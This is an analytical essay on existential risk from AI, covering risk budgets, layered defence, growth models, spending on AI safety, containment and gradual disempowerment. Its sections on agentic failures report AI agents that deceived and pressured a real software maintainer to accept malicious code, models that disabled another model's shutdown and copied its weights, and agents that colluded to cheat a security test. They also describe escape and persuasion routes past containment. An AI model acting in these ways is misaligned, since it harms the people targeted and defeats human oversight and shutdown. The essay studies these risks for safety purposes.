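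The 10% is only an illustration. Mathematics cannot tell a society how much risk to accept, but it does allow a comparison of the standards that people have proposed:

| Standard or estimate | Hazard per year | Risk per century | Risk over 1,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate for this century | 0.18% | 17% | 84% |
| Average time to failure of 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
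| 10% budget for 200 years of planning | 0.053% | 5.1% | 41% |
| 10% budget for 1,000 years | 0.0105% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Upper estimate of natural risk | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The average time to failure is the most misleading of these standards because it sounds more cautious than it is. Convergence suggests an average of several hundred to several thousand years, but with an average of 1,000 years, civilization will more likely than not fail within 1,000 years. Keeping the risk over that period to 10% requires an average of about 9,500 years.

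The standard is more lenient if humanity only has to survive long enough to plan, because the period is shorter. If people needed 200 years to decide what to do with the future, a 10% risk budget would allow five times the yearly hazard that it allows over a thousand years. If AI systems helped them finish in 20 years, it would allow 50 times as much. The more lenient standard makes sense only if the planning leads to a much lower risk afterwards.

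Ord's standard of indefinite security at first requires almost the same thing as a thousand-year budget. On his falling schedule, the risk starts at 1% per century, and nearly two thirds of the total 10% risk comes in the first 1,000 years. The standards diverge later, because Ord's requires the risk to keep falling. He thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because better institutions and a better understanding of risk help in many centuries at once, and because humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

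The most usable standard for governments is probably a fixed risk budget for a stated period, together with a duty to leave successors a lower hazard rate. Nearly all of the budget would cover dangers that people create. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 per year, which is about one-ninetieth of the annual risk that the thousand-year budget allows.

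Experience alone cannot show whether a society is within its risk budget. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.0105% per year, the chance of 50 years without one is 99.5%. At 0.18% per year, the chance is still 91%, so surviving half a century is weak evidence about which rate is the true one. Officials therefore have to use indirect indicators.

### Where resilience enters

A hazard rate combines the chance that something goes wrong with the chance that nobody stops it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, separate these by describing three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is:

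p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times with their budget, instead of comparing reductions in percentage points. In the example, reducing c by one point lowers the total by a tenth, while reducing e by one point lowers it by a fifth. Halving a probability usually gets harder as the easy measures run out, so a large budget should normally be split across all three layers.

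A probability close to 100% can be especially hard to halve. A large asteroid strike would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies than on trying to contain the impact. It may be similarly hard to stop an AI system that deliberately tries to kill everyone from getting through the resilience layer, since Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate attacker can anticipate survivors' plans. Shelters and food stores would probably help more in an AI-assisted pandemic or a power grid failure.

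Resilience can also make up for imperfect prevention. Suppose prevention and response together let through one global catastrophe every 500 years on average, a hazard of 0.2% per year. To stay within the thousand-year budget, a civilization would have to recover from about 95% of these catastrophes. If it could recover from only half, prevention and response would have to cut the rate of catastrophes almost tenfold.

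Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote about extinction, but this calculation applies the model to existential catastrophe in general, so e must also include unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. They consider it an open question how often a collapsed civilization would fail to recover. Resilience becomes more valuable as permanent collapse becomes more likely.

The multiplication is exact as long as g and e describe how the later layers perform after the earlier ones have failed. It can give the wrong answer when planners test each layer separately and assume that the failures are independent. If each of the three layers fails in 10% of tests and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if none of them works without a shared communications network that is down 5% of the time, all three fail together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often, even if each layer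 still fails in only 10% of tests. Halving the network's outages would roughly halve this figure, but better training for each team would hardly change it.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that planners learn less from counting safeguards than from checking what those safeguards depend on. Safeguards that share institutions or sources of information can fail together, just as those that share a network can. To avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say, for example, that officials should not keep their plans for a power cut on computers.

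One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The airport was so congested that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues fear that two global catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction even if humanity would have survived either one alone. Regional wars and poor global governance can weaken several layers of defence at once without threatening extinction themselves.

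Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a policy can reduce the total risk of existential catastrophe while lowering the chance of surviving a disaster if one occurs, because it may mainly prevent the disasters from which people would have recovered. They write the total risk as the sum of two parts: the probability of a civilization-scale disaster multiplied by the probability that it leads to an existential catastrophe, and the probability of reaching an existential catastrophe without any such disaster, for example through a gradual loss of human control.

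For example, suppose there is an 8% chance of a moderate disaster, which becomes an existential catastrophe 10% of the time, and a 2% chance of a severe disaster, which becomes one 50% of the time. The total risk is 0.8% + 1% = 1.8%, and humanity recovers from 82% of disasters. A new policy then prevents three quarters of the moderate disasters and none of the severe ones. The total risk falls to 0.2% + 1% = 1.2%, but humanity now recovers from only 70% of the remaining disasters. Officials who judged the policy by the recovery rate alone would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

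### Whether the danger is temporary

A falling schedule and a thousand-year budget are realistic only if today's risk can drop a long way and stay low. Thorstad examines this assumption in detail in *High risk, low reward*, where he calls it the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that risk will remain high for a few centuries and then fall to a low level if humanity survives.

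Thorstad first considers the case where the risk never falls. If each century has value v and carries the same risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, that is only four times the value of one century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds just a tenth of a century's value, whatever r is, because the people it saves face the same risk again in the next century.

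A temporary danger makes the same reduction much more valuable, but only if the danger is short and the later risk very low. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries like the present one, of reducing this century's 20% risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
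| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend. Over a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad questions whether the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail about how this would happen. Greater unity would lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so this change would make existential risk at most 20 times as important to their governments. More patient institutions would also help, but voters might reject a government far more patient than they are.

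The figure of 20 limits how much more governments would care about the risk, but not how far the risk would fall, which depends on what they could do about it. The effects of several moderate improvements could also multiply. If better institutions, safer technology and greater international trust each independently divided the risk by five, together they would divide it by 125. Thorstad accepts that a combination of improvements might be enough, but says nobody has yet made the argument in detail.

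The hypothesis matters even if it is unlikely. Someone who gave only a 1% chance to the best case in the table, and otherwise expected a constant 20% risk, would value the reduction at about 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value more than it weakens the case for trying to reduce it. It also favours lasting safeguards. In his model, reducing the risk by 90% is worth 0.9 centuries if the reduction lasts only this century and 45 if it applies in every century.

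Thorstad acknowledges that he does not assess the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. For AI policy, this is the most important gap in his analysis. AI could end the period quickly enough to satisfy his conditions, but a controlling entity with the wrong aims could itself be the existential catastrophe.

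### Whether growth makes the world safer

There is also an economic reason to expect a lasting fall in risk. In a 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a time of perils because it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of long-term survival. He acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if economic activity raised the risk strongly and research ran into sharply diminishing returns. One participant in a discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought the result depended mostly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

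Thorstad's objection about consumption was aimed at this draft. In the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology raises the risk directly. The hazard rate δ is:

δ = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume. The policy choice x is the share of this potential they consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous activities. The constant k sets the scale, and α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to consumption choices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society that spends all its new wealth on safety can always reduce the hazard.

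A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and if γ is below 1, it never approaches zero.

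In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and today's hazard is 0.1% per year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and in the long run it falls by around 0.4% per year, halving roughly every 170 years. Even with an ideal planner, humanity's chance of avoiding human-made catastrophe forever is about 65%. The remaining risk of about 35% is more than three times a 10% budget, partly because the planner discounts the future by 2% per year and so does not aim to maximize the chance of survival.

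Faster growth helps in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation would eventually make catastrophe certain, because the hazard would stay above zero. Slow growth could also be fatal, since with the simulation's values, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

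These results assume that all technologies advance together. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up. The acceleration can then reduce the chance of surviving forever from a positive number to zero. AI development could easily resemble this case if AI capabilities improved within months while inspectors and lawmakers took years to respond.

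The model also covers only state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, such as a nuclear arsenal that could go off in any year. It leaves out transition risk, which comes from developing a technology, such as through a one-time experiment that might go wrong. If the future contains a fixed series of dangerous experiments, doing them sooner does not change the total risk, but stopping before the most dangerous ones would lower it. Running many at once may be worse than running them one by one. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Transition risk can put an upper limit on this rate, according to a passage from that version reproduced in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

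Training a new AI system seems closer to a transition risk, while leaving powerful systems in wide use is a state risk. An argument for economic growth in general therefore does not settle how fast AI companies should move.

Assuming an ideal planner is a more serious weakness. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good, so every country benefits from it and has a reason to let others provide it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves accept that acceleration can increase the risk if policy fails badly enough. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing firms that choose between speed and safety. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether resources are above a certain level. The paper also finds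 that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

Spending also cannot always make us safer. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection technology, which people could use to protect the Earth or to send asteroids towards it. Ord thinks developing it would be a mistake for this reason. Nielsen has a similar worry about alignment research.

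The growth models therefore make a lasting fall in risk plausible but give little reason to expect it without deliberate policy. They show that richer societies have good reasons to spend more on safety, but they mostly leave out the institutions that affect whether governments and companies will do so.

### How much risk is worth accepting

Economists have also tried to estimate how much risk a rational society would take for the benefits of advanced AI. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming extremely rich. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over society's main decisions. They compare a future of abundance with several that end in extinction.

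If there is an upper limit to how good life can be at any one time, abundance cannot make up for much risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider this the realistic case, and they find that a planner who cannot reduce the risk to zero may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. If wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer, the possible gains can outweigh the risk of extinction, but even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

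In the growth model, a γ above 1 means that extra wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, so the assumption that gives humanity a chance of surviving forever also makes taking risks for the sake of abundance less attractive. But the economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces death rates. Bostrom's calculation for people already alive allowed such high risks for the same reason.

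Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

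In Jones's main case, AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If society also cares about one future generation the size of the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

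Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The average therefore supports a large programme only if officials have reason to think the spending would work, and they might need to start with smaller projects to find out.

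The remaining 0.67% fits easily into a 10% budget if AI poses only one risk, which then disappears. If each decade brought a similar risk from a new generation of technology, humanity would use up the budget in about 160 years. The thousand-year budget allows only about 0.1% per decade. Under Jones's main assumptions, however, people who care only about those now alive should stop paying for safety once the risk for the decade falls to about 0.24%, because further reductions would cost them more than they gain. Spending more would be justified only by concern for later generations or by cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

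## Agentic failures: AI systems that escape human direction

An agentic failure becomes an existential catastrophe only if an AI system with unintended aims gains so much power that people can never regain control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known argument that this could happen. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as a series of claims about the years up to 2070. People will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, the problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and that will be an existential catastrophe.

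Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the others. Experiments now support the early steps fairly well, but the last steps still depend almost entirely on reasoning.

### How training can produce the wrong aim

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour mostly through training, in which they reward some kinds of behaviour and the system learns whatever tends to earn the reward. One possible failure is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something that only resembles what they want. For example, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

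Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the reward is right. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value the keys themselves. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Seeking keys and seeking chests had led to much the same behaviour during training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two aims.

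*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) suggests that the human-written text used to train language models is another source of failure. This text records ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties as well as everyday kindness, so models learn that those with leverage often use it. Later training on human feedback makes cooperative behaviour more likely, but the paper argues that the coercive patterns remain and can return under pressure. If this is right, a model could behave dangerously without having goals alien to humans. However, this account is a theoretical interpretation, and other explanations fit the same behaviour.

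Thorstad accepts that some wrong aims will arise and escape detection, but he doubts that they will be wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophic system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. Thorstad thinks modern language models understand human values too well for that. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering.

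This answer shows that the model can infer what people want. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task, because several recent models have correctly identified an action as harmful to people and then taken it anyway.

### Why many aims favour power

More money, computing power or freedom to act would probably help an AI system achieve whatever goal it has, and being switched off would usually prevent it from achieving that goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Few people dispute that power would help with many aims, but it does not follow that most agents would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

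The argument about shutdown has a similar gap. Elliott Thornley imagines an agent with an off button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to achieve while running will reliably choose to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent could prefer to keep running in general and still prefer to stop on request, just as his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. He also notes that many aims would suffer badly in an existential catastrophe, so an agent that resisted shutdown in order to cause one would need unusual priorities.

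Thorstad asks for evidence about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of them seek power. If companies deploy thousands of differently trained systems, a very small share seeking power could be enough, provided one of those systems could succeed.

Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its aims. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A weak system's reassuring behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how a strong one will behave. This also means that people can reduce the danger by ensuring that no system has such a chance.

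### What current models have done

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. To test the limits of what they could do, AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

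In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks deception emerged because it looked like a way to finish a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete as intended, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

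Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm and fall outside the test.

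After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

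Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Such excuses can mislead anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

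*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes an experiment that bears more directly on shutdown. Researchers gave seven leading models tasks that, if completed, would lead to another AI model being shut down. They neither asked the models to protect the other model nor gave them an incentive to do so. Some models inflated the other's test scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, or changed files to disable the shutdown process. Gemini 3 Pro did the most to protect the other model. When it had reason to trust that model, it disabled the shutdown process in up to 95% of trials and copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in up to 97%. The rates were much lower when the two models had only a history of bad interactions.

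Critics object that such tests are artificial, and that models may behave badly because the situation seems to call for it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Even when told that they were helping real users, models classified between 15% and 55% of conversations as tests. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate further. A model that was hiding bad aims should behave well whenever it suspects a test, yet these models still misbehaved. Baek and colleagues suggest that the models were giving researchers the interesting results the researchers seemed to want. Among the internal features active when one open model behaved differently under monitoring, those related to ratings changed about three times as much as any other group, including those related to protecting goals. Baek and colleagues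 acknowledge that a cunning model might sometimes misbehave in a test on purpose, and conclude that researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart with current methods.

The objection is strongest against contrived experiments such as the one with Gemini 3 Pro. It is weaker against the AISI incident, which involved a real maintainer and the real internet. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and cannot say how often they would happen elsewhere. But if a model can mistake real people for part of a test, developers cannot rely on it to recognise real situations and behave well in them. The incident was also not unique. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, running in separate test environments, worked together that same month to cheat on a security test.

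These cases show that current models sometimes pursue a task by means their developers would forbid and sometimes interfere with shutdown, but they do not show that any model has a lasting aim of its own or seeks power for the long term.

### From an incident to a permanent loss

AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, although the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. It could do this because the agents were running on its own machines and none had tried to break out. A system that people could never stop would need much more. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system operating worldwide would depend on, all of which people can cut off today: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots.

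Humans would permanently lose control if the system could get what it needed without their help, or if they were no longer willing to cut it off. They might also become unwilling gradually, as society grew dependent on AI, without any system planning it. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might survive a shutdown by hiding pieces of itself on millions of household devices, along with a program that would monitor the news and reassemble the system once people had relaxed. He accepts that such a system would run very slowly.

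No AI system has come close to any of this. Copying weights in an experiment is a small part of it, because a copy does nothing until it runs on powerful computers that somebody owns and pays for. It is conjecture that a future system could manage the rest, since nobody has yet observed the capabilities it would need.

### Two forms of resilience

Gruetzemacher's paper, published in May 2026, covers what to do after people lose control of an AI system, but only in incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, so people must prevent those incidents. In the other incidents, responders first contain the system by cutting off the infrastructure it depends on. They must then neutralise it before they restore anything, because otherwise it may start again.

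Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of containment for a system that actively resists. The mildest isolates the system within a single facility. The next closes groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most drastic shuts down power and production on a wide scale, which could affect the food, water and medical care of billions of people, so he reserves it for cases where the alternative is humanity's disempowerment. Losses of control that arise by accident from interactions between systems instead require automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

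One form of resilience limits how bad an incident can get, so that regaining control always remains possible. Engineers could build robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. Power stations could keep physical off switches that nobody can disable remotely, and restarting a station could require two people on site. The other form of resilience limits the harm done by the response itself, through reserves of food and medicine, backup power and plans for keeping governments running. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know it will be survivable.

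An example shows how the two forms work together. Suppose a rogue system is running in data centres that also hold the records, test results and prescriptions of 200 hospitals. Let q be the probability that the system will kill L people if nobody acts, s the probability that disconnecting the data centres would stop it, and C the number of patients who would die because of the disconnection. Disconnecting saves lives on average if:

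q × s × L > C

Suppose L is 20,000 and s is 50%. If the hospitals have no fallback, C might be 2,000, and officials should disconnect the data centres only if q is above 20%. If the hospitals keep local copies of their records and staff have practised working on paper, C might be 200, and the threshold falls to 2%. A ceiling on the incident lowers the threshold by raising s instead of reducing C. If better security stopped the system from moving elsewhere and raised s to 80%, the threshold for the unprepared hospitals would fall from 20% to 12.5%.

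These numbers are invented, and C would grow every day that the data centres stayed off. Hospitals therefore need a fallback that lasts until responders have neutralised the system, which could take much longer than disconnecting it. Staff who can work using paper records for a day may be unable to do so for a month. With a threshold as low as 2%, as many as 49 out of 50 disconnections could also be unnecessary, and each would kill 200 people. Good detection would reduce the number of unnecessary disconnections, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He also says little about international coordination, even though a system spread across several countries would require it.

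Both forms of resilience may deter a system from trying to take control, because they make its success less certain. This fits Tarsney's finding that an agent's tendency to seek power is most predictable when it has a good chance of gaining nearly all of it. However, deterrence may fail if a system has little to lose. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks.

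Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because it requires neither a slowdown in AI development nor a solution to alignment. That seems right for hospital backups, which would also help during a power cut or a criminal cyberattack. The claim is less clearly right for the ceiling. He wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, but he does not know which organisation could manage such a large and continuing task.

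### Whether security engineering can contain a superintelligence

The case for containment is that defenders can constrain a superintelligence without outthinking it, by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Cryptography is the standard example. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, and a machine that tried 10³⁰ every second would need more than 10³⁹ years on average to find the right one. *Governable AI* (2025) argues that cryptographic protection holds against an opponent of any intelligence, as long as the keys stay secret and the underlying mathematical assumptions are true.

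Those conditions are hard to meet. Much of today's cryptography assumes that certain problems, such as factoring a very large number, are hard, but nobody has proved that they are. For factoring, mathematicians already know methods far faster than trying every possibility. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, warns that AI may discover new ways to break codes. Longer keys protect against faster computers, but they may not protect against new methods. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this kind of mathematics.

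Software that contains AI agents is even harder to secure. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a provable defence needs a precise assumption, such as that an attacker cannot tamper with a particular component, and that it is unclear what this assumption could be for AI agents. Conventional measures such as restricting access still stop many attacks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent more incidents like the one involving OpenAI's agents.

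People are another weak point. As engineers close off technical routes, a system has to rely more on persuasion, which is less certain to work and easier to notice. Suppose it must persuade two officials to restart a power station, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually succeed. But if each failure carries a 20% chance that someone reports it and responders shut the system down, its overall chance of success is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5%. If half its attempts worked, that chance would rise to about 83% with the same safeguards. In the AISI incident, the maintainer resisted the pressure, but AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

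*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) responds that persuasion is decisive only if a system can quickly use it to gain authority over something critical. That is a good reason to require several people's approval and physical presence for the most dangerous actions. The paper also accepts that if AI improves itself very fast, no operator could weaken a running system quickly enough, so containment has to be in place beforehand.

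Security engineering looks most promising where the thing to protect is simple, such as a switch that physically cuts the power, and least promising where the defence depends on complicated software or people's judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Gruetzemacher cites, regard the loss of control to a superintelligence as unmanageable. Gruetzemacher disagrees, but his examples assume the point in dispute, that systems which are secure today would also resist a superintelligence. Engineers can test their defences only against existing AI systems, so a successful test is weak evidence that the defences would hold against a much more capable one. This is a reason for developers to increase capabilities in small steps and test containment again after each step.

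## Systemic failures: harm with no single system at fault

Off switches and containment help when one AI system misbehaves, but they do little when every system does roughly what its owner wants and the harm comes from the combined effect of what all the owners do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any system planning to take over.

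### The gradual disempowerment argument

Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also can't function without people. An employer has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

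In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. If AI could do almost all work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, unless they received a share of the proceeds, their influence as customers. Companies would find it hard to limit their use of AI, because a firm whose staff checked every decision would be slower than a rival whose staff did not. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

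Governments would need people less too. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers has pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove that check. AI systems might also write laws too complex for citizens to follow without an AI to interpret them.

The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that produce and consume content could keep spreading such a belief. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later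 models, and people could then easily get other companies' models to imitate Sydney.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government may fail to correct a bad economy, and voters may fail to correct a bad government, because influence can also run the other way. They give the example of tobacco companies, which used their money to sway both lawmakers and public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly pay for campaigns against restrictions on AI, earn more as a result and pay for larger campaigns.

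This process could end in two ways. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have almost no say in where society goes. The second outcome would not show up in GDP figures, which might even look excellent.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. Ministers consider cutting $10 billion from schools and clinics. The cut would leave people sicker and less skilled, and they would pay 15% less tax, or $12 billion. The government would be $2 billion worse off, so even ministers who cared only about revenue would reject the cut.

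Suppose AI does most of the work, and the government collects $90 billion from AI profits and only $10 billion from people. The same 15% fall costs it $1.5 billion, so the cut leaves it $8.5 billion better off. Protest also loses force. A strike that stopped half of all human work for a month would cost the government about $0.4 billion in tax, down from about $3.3 billion before.

The government could use its AI revenue to pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but people would then depend for their living on a government that hardly depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because redistribution addresses the economic problem by relying more heavily on the state just when the state has less reason to serve its citizens.

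The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that such states neglect their people, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. These two countries illustrate a different part of the argument, because their governments spend generously on citizens but give them little political power. Norway also earns a lot from oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests that governments should settle how to tax AI, and what citizens can claim from the proceeds, while they still depend on their citizens. *Position* likewise recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so.

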